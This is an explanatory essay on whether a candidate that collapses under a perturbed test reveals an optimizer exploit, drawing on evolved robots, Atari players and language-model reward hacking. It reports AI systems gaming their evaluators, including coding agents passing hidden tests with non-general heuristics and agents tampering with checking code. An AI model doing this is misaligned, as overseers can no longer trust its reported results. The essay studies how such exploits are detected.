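# Does a result that breaks when its test is changed reveal an optimizer exploit?

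## The rule of thumb and the terms it needs

Engineers often leave the design of a robot, a game-playing program or a piece of software to an automatic search. The search generates many candidates, rates each with a scoring program, then keeps the best and varies them further. Sometimes the winner scores well only because the scoring program has a flaw. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, bred simulated soft robots out of small flexible cubes and rated each robot by how far its centre of mass had moved after ten cycles of muscle contraction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some robots in that line of work evolved into bodies of only a few cubes that drifted quickly across the ground. They moved this way because a coarse time step let them sink into the ground and the simulator then pushed them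 out.

A common rule of thumb is meant to catch such results even when nobody has found the flaw. It involves changing the test a little and scoring the same candidate again. According to the rule, an exploit will collapse, losing most of its score at once, while a genuine solution will degrade gracefully, losing a little score for a little change. The rule is appealing because it only requires running the test again, without reading the candidate's code or watching it move.

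Researchers also rely on this reasoning outside robotics. *EVOL* (2026) describes a search that plans sequences of lessons for online learners and scores each sequence on a simulated student. The simulated student answers correctly whenever its estimated mastery of a topic exceeds one half, and the researchers worried that the search had learned to exploit that sharp threshold. So they scored the finished planners, without retraining them, on simulated students whose mastery sets the probability of a correct answer. The planners still ranked first, and the researchers wrote that this "weakens the hypothesis" of an exploit. That wording is suitably careful, because the new test removed one suspected flaw but left in place any flaw that both versions of the student share.

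The rule is more specific for language models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles and then renamed the objects in them, because a shortcut, unlike a real rule, stops working when the names change. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) applied the same idea to programming, where a cheating program "should pass the visible tests but fail the holdout tests".

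### Optimizers, evaluators and exploits

An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring candidates. Examples include artificial evolution, reinforcement learning (which trains an agent by trial, error and reward), and a language-model agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass.

The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score. For a walking robot, it is the simulator and the formula for distance. For a computer game, it is the emulator that runs the game and the game's points counter. For a submitted program, it includes the test cases, the timer and the test harness, which is the code that runs the program, checks its output and records the result. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to brake landing aircraft and called the evaluator "a single point of failure", since one simulator scored every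 program the search produced.

An exploit is a candidate whose score comes from a flaw in the evaluator or the scoring rule, not from doing the intended task. Recent papers mostly call this reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate cases where the reward itself is wrong from cases where the environment has a bug or a missing constraint, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction still matters for the rule. The drifting soft robots depended on a badly simulated floor. But Lehman and colleagues also describe virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred in the 1990s for average speed over the ground, which grew tall and rigid and fell over. Falling over requires only gravity, so a finer time step would not stop it.

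A genuine solution does the intended task, even if its method is unexpected or depends on a quirk of the system that runs it. Babak Hodjat, testing a distributed computing platform, used an evolutionary search to find rules for forwarding a selected input signal. The search returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, but when they ran one of these solutions on every possible input, every answer was right. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

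Some candidates fit neither label. Gabor and colleagues found programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return one fixed answer for all large ones. They classed these as heuristic solutions, which they considered undesirable but not blatant cheating.

### Ways of changing the test

An evaluation perturbation is a change to the test that should not matter to a genuine solution, or should matter only in proportion to its size. The usual kinds are these:

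- A new random seed changes the chance events behind the test. The *EVOL* researchers used new seeds, and different subsets of the data, to train four alternative versions of their simulated student.
- A different time step changes how much simulated time passes between one calculation of forces and positions and the next. Feldt set it to 62.5 milliseconds.
- Sensor noise changes what the candidate observes, and action noise changes what it does. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study of how researchers test game-playing programs on Atari games, introduced "sticky actions": at each step, with a set probability such as 0.25, the game repeats the player's previous move in place of the new one.
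- A different starting state changes where the test begins, for instance after a random number of idle moves or partway through a game that a human played.
- Renamed objects change the labels in a problem and leave its logic alone. In the puzzles of Helff and colleagues, train0 becomes t1, but a red car stays red.
- Unseen test cases change the questions. Gabor and colleagues held back 30 per cent of the test cases for each programming problem, up to ten, and did not tell the agents.

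Each kind of perturbation changes only part of the evaluator. Machado and colleagues point out that a random starting state leaves an Atari game fully predictable from then on, so a program that memorizes moves can still do well, and that idle moves at the start have no effect in Freeway. A perturbation can also change the task. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life with one wrong hop at the edge. If the evaluator swaps in random moves, even a skilled player loses lives. Sticky actions are gentler because a player who sees the edge coming can stop pressing before reaching it.

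To apply the word "should" in the definition, someone has to judge before the test that a change ought not to break a genuine solution. For renamed objects, that judgement follows from logic, because a rule about red cars cannot depend on the train's name. For changes to noise, time steps and starting states, it is an engineer's expectation about the task, and the second half of the rule is only as reliable as that expectation.

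### Retained score

A single number makes results comparable across tests. Write d for the size of the perturbation. The retained score is then

R(d) = (mean score at perturbation size d) / (score at d = 0).

A candidate with R = 1 has lost none of its score, and one with R = 0.1 has lost nine tenths of it. The results of Helff and colleagues give an example, with the share of puzzles passed as the score. On the 250 hardest puzzles, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed the ordinary check but failed once the objects were renamed. About 3 per cent of its answers passed both checks. Its pass rate therefore fell from roughly 77 per cent to 3 per cent, so its R is about 0.04. The larger GPT-5 solved half of the same puzzles under both checks and gave only one answer that passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming, so its R is about 0.99.

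R is based on average scores, so it can hide how individual scores changed. Each answer from GPT-5 nano kept its whole score or lost all of it, and the 96 per cent loss was in the average. Similarly, an R of 0.5 for a walking robot could mean that it walks half as far in every trial or that it falls at once in half of them. Anyone applying the rule needs to see the spread of scores as well as their mean.

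The ratio also makes sense only for a score that starts above zero and rises with quality. Feldt scored braking programs by adding up penalties, so a perfect program would get zero and R would be undefined. In that case, R can be calculated from another measure, such as the share of the 10,000 test landings in which the program stayed within its limits (96 per cent for the best one). There is also no natural unit for d that would allow a doubled time step to be compared with a 25 per cent chance of a repeated move. Renaming is either on or off, so it has no size. So when researchers report a collapse "under a small change", the reader has to ask what they counted as small.

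The candidate must also stay frozen between the two measurements, as it did in *EVOL*. Machado and colleagues instead trained each algorithm from scratch under sticky actions before comparing scores. A ratio from their results therefore compares two separately trained players, which tells us about the algorithm but does not measure how one finished player responds to a disturbance.

### Three response curves

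Plotting R against d gives a response curve, and three shapes matter for the rule.

In a collapse, the curve drops steeply right next to zero, so the smallest change removes most of the score and larger changes remove little more. An open-loop policy, meaning a fixed sequence of actions that ignores what the agent observes, could plausibly produce this shape, because after one disturbance every later action comes at the wrong moment.

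In gradual loss, performance declines steadily as disturbances become more frequent or more severe. A closed-loop policy, which reacts to what it observes, can recover after a disturbance, but it loses some performance with each correction.

The remaining shape is a flat line, where the score does not change. The rule as usually worded does not cover this case, although in practice people tend to read a flat line as a pass. A flat line has at least three possible causes. The candidate may have found a solution that does not depend on what changed, as a correct logical rule does not depend on names. The perturbation may have had no effect on the test, like the idle moves in Freeway. Or the candidate may exploit a flaw present in every version of the test.

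### Where the rule goes wrong

Under the rule, a candidate is an exploit if and only if its score fails to survive a perturbation. In practice, some exploits keep their scores and others lose them, and the same is true of candidates that aren't exploits.

| | Fragile: collapses under a small perturbation | Robust: keeps its score or loses it gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Lists of individual answers in place of a logical rule (Helff and colleagues) | Aircraft-braking programs that overflowed the force calculation (Lehman and colleagues) |
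| Genuine solution | Unstable singularities in fluid equations (Wang and colleagues) | Light-seeking robots that spin towards the lamp (Lehman and colleagues) |

The rule works for the lists and for the spinning robots. A list containing "train0 goes east" is useless once train0 is renamed. The spinning robots were physical machines with two wheels and two light sensors. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected them to evolve the textbook behaviour of steering smoothly towards the light, but many spun instead. Spinning looked wasteful, but it still worked at high motor speeds where the textbook method failed, and it was less affected by differences between robots. The drifting soft robots probably belong with the lists, though the evidence is indirect. The repair changed the time-step calculation, the damping at the ground and the minimum body size together, so it doesn't show what a finer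 time step alone would have done.

The rule misleads in the other two cells, in opposite directions. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used neural networks to find solutions of fluid equations in which gradients become infinite. These solutions are fragile discoveries: they are genuine, but any slight change to the fluid's starting state destroys them. Someone applying the rule mechanically would reject them.

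The aircraft-braking programs are robust exploits, meaning that they keep their score under the perturbations applied. They commanded a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, and they scored almost perfectly even when the aircraft landing were heavy bombers. They are known to be robust only across the aircraft that the simulator offered, because Lehman and colleagues mention no trials with noise or a different time step. An engineer who varied only the aircraft would have approved a controller that would wreck a real plane.

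Both errors can occur in a single experiment. When Gabor and colleagues checked flagged programs by hand, they found honest solutions that had failed one hidden test because they ran too slowly or missed an edge case. They also found three programs from Anthropic's Claude Code that passed every test, visible and hidden, using a heuristic that does not solve the general problem. More hidden tests might have caught those three. They would help less against what *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls tampering, where an agent edits the code that does the checking, because the edited checker would also grade the new tests as long as it remains in use.

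Reducing one of the two errors also increases the other. If an engineer makes the test harsher, with more noise or a stricter limit on how much score a candidate may lose, it will expose more exploits but also reject more fragile discoveries. Against a flaw like the overflow, a harsher version of the same test may not help at all, because the faulty arithmetic still computes the score.

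## Why exploits of a simulator should collapse

An exploit works only if the simulator contains a flaw and the candidate matches that flaw closely enough to trigger it. Lehman and colleagues give an example from the jumping creatures that Karl Sims bred in 1994. A creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code, and the error threw it into the air. Evolution had fitted this movement to one version of the code, and there is no reason to expect it to work in a version with different rounding or a different time step. A creature that jumps by pushing against the ground also relies on the simulator, but only on things like gravity and friction, which any reasonable version contains.

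### Free energy from a coarse time step

For one exploit, we can calculate how much of the gain should disappear when the simulator's time step changes. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred creatures made of blocks for tasks such as swimming, in populations of several hundred. In early runs, some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simple Euler method the simulator used to step through time, which worked well for typical motion but built up errors when parts moved fast.

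A simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It calculates positions and speeds at one moment, jumps ahead by a short time step h, and calculates them again. The explicit Euler method assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during the jump. The simplest stand-in for a twitching limb is a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, speed v and frequency w in radians per second. The spring pulls the weight back with acceleration −w²x, so each Euler step produces the new values

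x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting in the new values gives

E′ = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²].

When we multiply this out, the terms −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv cancel, which leaves

E′ = (1 + w²h²)E.

Roussel (2019) derives the same factor in *Symplectic integration methods*, and the lecture notes *Harmonic motion* contain the equivalent result for a pendulum. A real frictionless spring keeps its energy, so the true factor is 1. Because the extra term w²h² is always positive, the errors never cancel.

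One simulated second contains 1/h steps, so it multiplies the energy by (1 + w²h²)^(1/h). The table gives this factor for a fast limb, which moves back and forth about three times a second, and a slow one, which takes about three seconds per stroke.

| Time step h (seconds) | Energy after one second, fast limb (w = 20) | Energy after one second, slow limb (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5 times | 1.04 times |
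| 0.005 | 7.3 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.001 | 1.49 times | 1.004 times |
| 0.0001 | 1.04 times | 1.0004 times |

The slow limb's energy grows by only 4 per cent at the coarsest step, which is why the Euler method looked adequate for ordinary swimming. The fast limb's energy grows roughly 50-fold at that step, but only 1.5-fold when the step is ten times finer. Its free energy, the amount above what it started with, therefore falls by 99 per cent, from about 49 times the starting energy to about half of it. A creature that swims with slow strokes would lose almost nothing from the same change.

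These numbers fit the rule less well than they first seem to. If an engineer shortens the step by only a tenth, to 0.009, the fast limb still multiplies its energy about 35-fold. The gain falls steeply but smoothly as the step shrinks, so someone who tried only small changes could mistake the fall for graceful degradation. Making the step coarser raises the gain, to more than 1,600-fold at h = 0.02. There is no reason for a genuine swimmer to do far better in a worse simulation, so a sudden jump in score is as suspicious as a sudden fall.

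Drag makes the loss more abrupt. Suppose the water removes energy at a rate g per second. Averaged over a cycle, each Euler step then multiplies the energy by 1 − gh + w²h², so the limb gains energy only if h is larger than g/w². With w = 20 and g = 3, that critical step is 0.0075 seconds. At h = 0.01 the twitching limb's energy grows 2.7-fold in a second, while at h = 0.005 it shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial value.

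A whole creature is more complicated than a spring, because its muscles also do work and its joints limit its movement. Lehman and colleagues say that the creatures evolved other ways of moving after Sims repaired the simulator, but they don't describe anyone retesting a twitcher that had already evolved with a smaller time step. The time-step case therefore rests on a calculation about the flaw, supported by the successful repair.

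Changing the integration method is a sharper test than changing the time step. *Differential Equations*, a page from a university physics course, applies a Runge-Kutta method, which combines several estimates of the motion within each step, to the same kind of spring. The spring slowly loses energy, and tighter error limits reduce the loss without turning it into a gain. With that method, twitching would lose energy. Roussel describes an alternative, the semi-implicit Euler method, which calculates the new position first and uses it to calculate the new speed. As long as the step is short compared with the swing, the spring's energy then fluctuates slightly but does not drift. The physics engine DART uses a semi-implicit scheme by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. A twitcher bred in Sims's first simulator would stop gaining energy in that engine, even at the same time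 step, because the exploit needs an integration error that adds energy.

### Soft robots that lengthened their own time step

Lehman and colleagues explain that the soft-robot simulator of Cheney and colleagues saved computing time by estimating how short a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution exploited this by reducing the robots to a few cells. The resulting long time step let their lowest cells sink into the ground, which set off the drifting.

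A rough calculation shows why this exploit should also depend on the time step. A cell moving downwards at speed v travels a distance vh in a step of length h, so it can get that far into the ground without meeting resistance. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness k, it can then give the cell up to ½k(vh)² of energy that the cell never put in. At one metre per second, shortening the step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the possible depth from one centimetre to one millimetre, and the possible energy gain to a hundredth. The cells might then bounce more often, so the energy gained per second could fall by less.

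Anyone testing such a robot has to set the step directly, because adding cells would shorten the step but also change the robot itself. A new random seed would leave both the step and the ground contact unchanged, so the robot would keep drifting. The coincidence disappears only if the engineer changes the part of the simulator it depends on, and an engineer who has not noticed the flaw does not know which part that is.

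### Randomizing everything that has no basis in reality

One answer is to vary every feature of the simulation that the designer has no reason to trust. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) turned this idea into a method for evolving robot controllers in simulation that would also work on real robots. The method starts from the fact that every simulation leaves out parts of the world and models the rest inexactly.

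The designer first chooses a base set, which consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires and the simulator must therefore model, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The simulator also contains implementation aspects, which are arbitrary values and processes that fill the gaps and correspond to nothing real. Suppose a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. That range is a fact about the robot, but whether the simulator always returns 7 or draws from the whole range is an artefact of the programming.

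A controller that relies only on the base set should work on the real robot if it can tolerate small inaccuracies in the model, but one that relies on an artefact will probably fail. So Jakobi gave each artefact a new random setting at the start of every trial and averaged the score over several trials. A controller that depends on an artefact then does well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower on average than one that ignores the artefact. The base set also varies between trials, but only by about as much as the designer believes the model could be wrong.

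The variation has to be between trials. If the same extra noise is present in every trial, it becomes a dependable feature of the simulation, and controllers in Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved to rely on it.

Lehman and colleagues describe a simple artefact of this kind in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. Simulated agents had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, but the experimenters had unintentionally alternated the two. High-scoring networks evolved that ignored nearly all the sensory information and just reversed their most recent result. The experimenters solved the problem by randomizing the order. If food and poison then come equally often, a network that alternates is right only half the time, while one that has learned to recognize the objects does as well as before.

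Jakobi tried the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that same side at a T-junction. The simulation used two straight corridors in place of the T-junction. After the robot drove down the first, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the sensor readings from that stretch of wall were an artefact. In some trials the program returned maximum readings there, in others low ones, and in others random ones.

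The technical report *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997) lists the other settings that changed from trial to trial. The corridors were 13 to 23 centimetres wide, the lit section was 2 to 12 centimetres long, the first corridor was 40 to 60 centimetres long, and the robot started at an angle of up to 22.5 degrees to either side. The score was the distance travelled plus 100 points for a correct turn, averaged over ten trials. A controller that chose its turn from a random artefact would get the bonus about half the time, so it would score about 50 points less on average than one that remembered the lamp.

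Jakobi then ran one evolved controller on a real Khepera 60 times, 20 times in each of three corridor widths, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, outside the range used in evolution.

The second task was harder. A robot with a camera, hanging from an overhead frame in a black arena, had to steer towards a white paper triangle and away from a white square. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task on the real robot, without simulation. According to Jakobi, those controllers were about 80 per cent reliable in suitable lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under lamps that flashed at different frequencies.

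Jakobi's simulation fixed only the ranges of brightness on the walls, from 0 to 13 for the black surface and from 14 to 15 for the white shapes. The way brightness varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and points on the floor and ceiling could take any value. Under the flashing lamps, a controller evolved in this simulation reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the light.

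These results show that controllers can succeed in reality after evolving in a very crude simulation, which for the Khepera was about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. They are weaker evidence that the randomization was responsible, because Jakobi reports no comparison group that evolved in the same simulations without it. In the triangle task, the controllers also had a different design from the earlier ones, because the original design repeatedly failed to evolve at all in the randomized simulation. Jakobi claims only "some evidence" for the hypothesis.

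The earlier triangle controllers also fit the rule poorly. They had no simulator to exploit, and in the right light they usually did what their designers wanted, but they failed when the lighting changed. The failure showed that they depended on the lighting, which made them bad solutions only if the task included coping with different light. By Jakobi's argument, a controller that relies on an artefact should fail when the artefact changes. The rule of thumb reverses this inference, going from failure to reliance on an artefact, but other kinds of dependence can cause the same failure.

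Even the forward inference, from exploit to collapse, holds only if the engineer finds the artefacts. Jakobi calls this the most difficult part of making them unreliable, since they can be subtle by-products of the modelling. The random versions must also share nothing that a controller could use. If a faulty collision routine stays the same in every trial, a controller can still rely on it, however much the corridor widths and sensor readings vary.

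### Why the top scorer is the likeliest exploit

A search picks its winner for its high score, which strengthens the case for distrusting that winner. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, worked with a four-legged walking robot and a small wheeled one. They argued that high performance in simulation often conflicts with successful transfer to the real robot, because the fittest simulated gaits tend to rely on physics that the simulator models badly. So they gave the search a second goal, to keep the difference between simulated and real behaviour small. Trials on a real robot are slow, so they ran only about ten and used the results to estimate that difference for the remaining candidates.

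Simple statistics lead to the same expectation. Write a candidate's simulated score as q + e, where q is how well it really does the task and e is what the simulator's errors add or subtract. A search that keeps the highest score out of thousands will favour candidates with a large e as well as those with a large q. If q and e are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, then on average half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate comes from error. If the standard deviation of e is three times that of q, error accounts for nine tenths of the lead. When the engineer scores the winner again in a simulator whose errors are unrelated to the old ones, the part of the lead that came from error should disappear.

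By the same calculation, a moderate loss is only weak evidence of an exploit. The winner's score tends to have been raised somewhat by e, even if its gait exploits nothing, so it should usually lose something in the new simulator. The calculation also assumes that the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, which is doubtful when both simulators use the same physics engine.

### The argument from volume

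Separate reasons support the other half of the rule, that genuine solutions degrade gracefully. One is that a closed-loop policy uses feedback, which helps it cope with a worn motor or a slightly wrong model as well as with noise. But a fixed action can also be robust if the task leaves enough room for error. Jakobi gives the example of firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, which works even if the aim is off by a metre.

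Another reason is that a search should tend to find strategies that tolerate changes to the controller before it finds delicate ones. A controller is a list of numbers, such as the strengths of its connections, and a strategy works as long as those numbers stay within certain ranges. The wider the ranges, the more of the search space the strategy fills, and the more likely a search is to land on it. If one strategy tolerates twice as much variation as another in each of ten independent numbers, it fills 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much of the space.

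The light-seeking robots of Watson and Ficici illustrate this. The textbook design, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, connects the left light sensor to the right wheel and the right sensor to the left wheel. More light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left, towards the lamp. Lehman and colleagues report that this design needs a delicate balance between the connections, because the robot has to keep switching between slight turns in each direction. It therefore occupies a tiny part of the search space, while spinning occupies an extremely large part, because a robot can loop tightly or loosely and still work its way towards the light.

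On the floor, the spinning robots also coped better with higher motor speeds and differences in hardware, and they were less likely to get stuck in the corners of the arena. The link with volume is easy to see for motor speed. A faster motor has much the same effect as stronger connections to the wheels, so a strategy that works across a wide range of connection strengths should also work across a wide range of speeds.

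But a controller that still works when its own settings change may not still work when the test changes. A walking robot might work with many different connection strengths and still fall over on a slightly softer floor, if none of those strengths would help it there. A search can also find a delicate solution if it runs for long enough or if scores improve steadily along the way to it.

Exploits can also be easy to find because they occupy a large volume of the search space. Under Sims's Euler method, creatures could gain energy by twitching fast, without precise timing, and in the soft-robot simulator a low cell count was enough to produce a long time step. Both exploits depended on a setting that an engineer could change, unlike Sims's falling towers.

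## Evidence from Atari games: memorized play, learned play and two game bugs

For physics simulators, the case for the rule rests mostly on calculation. For Atari 2600 games, there are measurements. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers ran game-playing programs with and without small disturbances and published the scores. They mainly used the Arcade Learning Environment, a research package built around an emulator. The package shows a program the screen, passes on its joystick moves and reports the points.

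### A player that only remembers

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers instead used a number generator that always began from the same seed but advanced on every frame, including during the title screen. The numbers a game used therefore depended on how long a person took to start playing. A computer player that always starts at the same moment gets the same numbers every time, so the same moves always lead to the same score.

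Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to show how far a player can get on this predictability alone. It stores a tree of histories, where a history is the full list of actions taken and screens seen since the game began. After each game the Brute works back from the end and updates the value of every action along the way:

value of action a after history h = reward for a + best value known after the resulting history.

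Actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. In a predictable game, each value is therefore a total that it has already achieved and can achieve again by repeating the same moves. In the next game it follows the best branch and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It tries random actions less often near the start of the game, where it has already been many times.

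The Brute never learns to recognize enemies, but in an earlier test under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### What a delay of a few milliseconds did

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions as the disturbance. In their experiments, each decision lasted five frames of a sixtieth of a second each. At each frame until the new action took effect, the emulator had a one-in-four chance of repeating the old one. The delay was k frames with probability 0.75 × 0.25^k, which averages a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

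The delay should hardly affect a player who watches the screen, but it ruins exact replay. The chance that 20 changes of action in a row all arrive on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

The researchers compared the Brute with two learning programs on five games. DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a neural network to predict from the screen how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa makes similar predictions with a simpler formula based on the relative positions of coloured blobs. Each program trained for 50 million frames, nearly ten days of play, and the scores are averages over its last 100 games. The table gives the score without sticky actions, the score with them, and the retained score R.

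| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 (0.04) | 4,173 → 3,411 (0.82) | 3,501 → 3,123 (0.89) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 (0.38) | 2,098 → 1,851 (0.88) | 4,687 → 4,552 (0.97) |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 (0) | 32.1 → 31.8 (0.99) | 32.2 → 31.6 (0.98) |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 (0.13) | 1,340 → 1,204 (0.90) | 1,397 → 1,431 (1.02) |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 (0.10) | 723 → 583 (0.81) | 673 → 687 (1.02) |

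This is the pattern the rule predicts. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute had about twice DQN's score, and sticky actions cut the Brute's score by about 96 per cent in Asterix and about 90 per cent in Space Invaders. Random moves would earn most of the score it had left in Asterix, since they get 210 points there, according to the score tables in *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021). If we subtract those 210 points from both scores, the Brute's R falls from 0.04 to 0.015, while DQN's stays at 0.89. Memorizing did not work well in every game, though, and in Freeway the Brute barely scored even in the predictable version.

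Whether the Brute counts as an exploit depends on the task. Its sequence for Space Invaders does shoot invaders, and it would earn the same points on a real console if someone could reproduce the timing. But Machado and colleagues wanted to measure general competence at games, and for that purpose the emulator's predictability is a flaw in the evaluator.

Each program trained afresh under sticky actions, so these values of R describe learning methods. The Brute had 50 million frames to adapt, and the researchers had modified it to estimate the chances of different outcomes, but it still failed because the tree grows too fast. If two games have the same 20 changes of action, the chance that all their delays match is only about 1 in 27,000, so the Brute keeps reaching histories it has never seen.

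DQN's high R shows that it can learn to play about equally well with or without the delays, but not that a network trained without them would still play well once they were switched on. There is some reason to expect that it would, since DQN and Sarsa both chose a random action in one out of a hundred decisions during training. This disturbed their play roughly every eight seconds, even in the games listed in the table as undisturbed.

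### Testing finished players

Hausknecht and Stone did test finished players, using two agents produced by HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. One, which they call the memorizing agent, evolved on fully predictable games. The other evolved on the same games with a random action in one frame out of 200 on average. It scored lower than the memorizing agent when nothing disturbed the game.

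The researchers then ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of disturbance:

- Up to 499 idle moves at the start changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. They also did considerable damage to the other agent.
- Random actions during play badly hurt the memorizing agent, even at a rate of one frame in 200.
- Random repeats of the last action hurt the memorizing agent just as much and had very little effect on the other one.

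These results support the rule more directly than the Brute's do, because nobody retrained the agents. But they are rougher, because each agent played each game once per setting, and R cannot be calculated from the published scores, which are normalized across games. The second agent had also evolved with random actions, which gave it practice for two of the three tests.

A finished sequence of moves fails when the game starts at a different moment, but a program that keeps learning can memorize a new sequence for each start. This explains why Hausknecht and Stone found that idle moves disrupted the memorizing agent in almost every game, while Machado and colleagues write that Brute-like methods still perform well with random starting states. With between 0 and 30 idle moves, there are at most 31 starts to learn. Fifty million frames hold at least 2,700 games, or about 90 for each start.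 Once the early screens show which start it has, the Brute can treat each one as a separate puzzle. Sticky actions, by contrast, keep producing new situations until the game ends.

So an engineer who tested the Brute only with random starts could have concluded that it was a competent player. Machado and colleagues also considered making each action last a random number of frames, but then a program cannot react to anything that happens before the action ends. Letting the game continue while the program chooses its next action would also discourage memorizing, but the results would depend on the computer's speed.

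Both teams chose their disturbance knowing what they wanted it to do. Hausknecht and Stone looked for noise that would lower the memorizing agent's scores but not the other agent's. Machado and colleagues required a disturbance that would not hinder algorithms that don't rely on predictability. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means they designed the test around a flaw they already understood. An engineer with a suspicious score and no known flaw can't choose a test this way. Even a well-chosen test can miss some cases. Hausknecht and Stone acknowledge in a footnote that repeating actions has no effect on a program that only ever presses one button.

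### Two bugs in Q\*bert

The Atari results are less clear-cut when the flaw is in the game itself. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied an evolution strategy from the 1970s to eight games. The strategy starts with a neural network of 1.7 million random weights. In each round it makes 798 slightly altered copies, has each copy play the game once, and replaces the network with a weighted average of the best 50. The researchers ran this three times per game, for ten hours on 400 processors. They then tested each final network in 30 games, each starting after up to 30 idle moves. The network always picked its top-rated action, so only the starting conditions differed between the 30 games.

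A player finishes a level of Q\*bert by hopping on every cube in the pyramid to change its colour, while avoiding enemies. One evolved network finished the first level and then hopped around in a way that looked random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. But the network got only a low score in 22 of its 30 games.

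One of the three Q\*bert networks has a mean of 263,242 and a standard deviation of 433,050, which fits the description. If the eight successful games had similar scores, and the 22 others had scores similar to one another, these figures imply roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points for each success and a few thousand for each failure. Measured against a successful game, R is about 0.27, though no single game scored 27 per cent of a successful game's total.

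This looks like the collapse expected of exploits under the rule, and a very mild disturbance caused it. The researchers list 12 results for Q\*bert, covering two search methods and two training times, and nine of them have no spread. Idle moves made no difference to those networks, but they usually made the blinking trick fail.

A second network found a different way to score without finishing the level. It repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at first thought the network was losing a life each time and earning enough points to win another. In fact, the game has a bug and doesn't count the jump as a lost life.

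The researchers don't say which network used this trick. It may be the one that averaged 16,673 points with a standard deviation of only 6. Q\*bert scores come in steps of 25, and 28 games ending on 16,675 points and two on 16,650 would give exactly this mean and spread. A loop that continued until time ran out could easily produce such uniform scores. But the researchers also trained networks with five other settings whose individual results they don't list, and the network that used the trick may be one of those. Steady scores are also weak evidence in this game, since a network that scored only 1,250 got the same result all 30 times.

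A human player's account gives better evidence that one bug is reliable and the other is not. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), FujiSkunk remembers setting off the blinking bug years earlier but "never could get it to happen consistently". It seemed to require moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, probably with the snake Coily still on the board. The player also writes that luring Coily off the top cube by jumping at the same moment "does work every time". These are one person's recollections, but they suggest that the game contains both a fragile exploit and a dependable one. A test that slightly changes the timing would catch the fragile exploit but could easily miss the dependable one.

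Another player in the thread, gsampson35, reports reproducing the blinking bug on a real console by following the network's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving along the bottom two rows. If this is right, the flaw is in the game, not the emulator, so running the network on a different emulator might not have exposed it. The bug would also be less fragile than the network's way of reaching it, because a player who knows when to pause can trigger it on purpose. A network that learned to wait for the right moment might succeed from most starts.

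People could see that the game was misbehaving, so the collapse isn't what identified the blinking as a bug, either. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, as saying that it "certainly doesn't look right".

### Ordinary play that was just as fragile

The same evolution strategy also produced fragile players that used no reported bug. For three of the Atari games, the table shows the mean score and standard deviation of its three final networks over 30 plays.

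| Game | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| Breakout | 106 ± 158 | 80 ± 143 | 13 ± 18 |
| Pong | 21 ± 0 | 11 ± 18 | −10 ± 19 |

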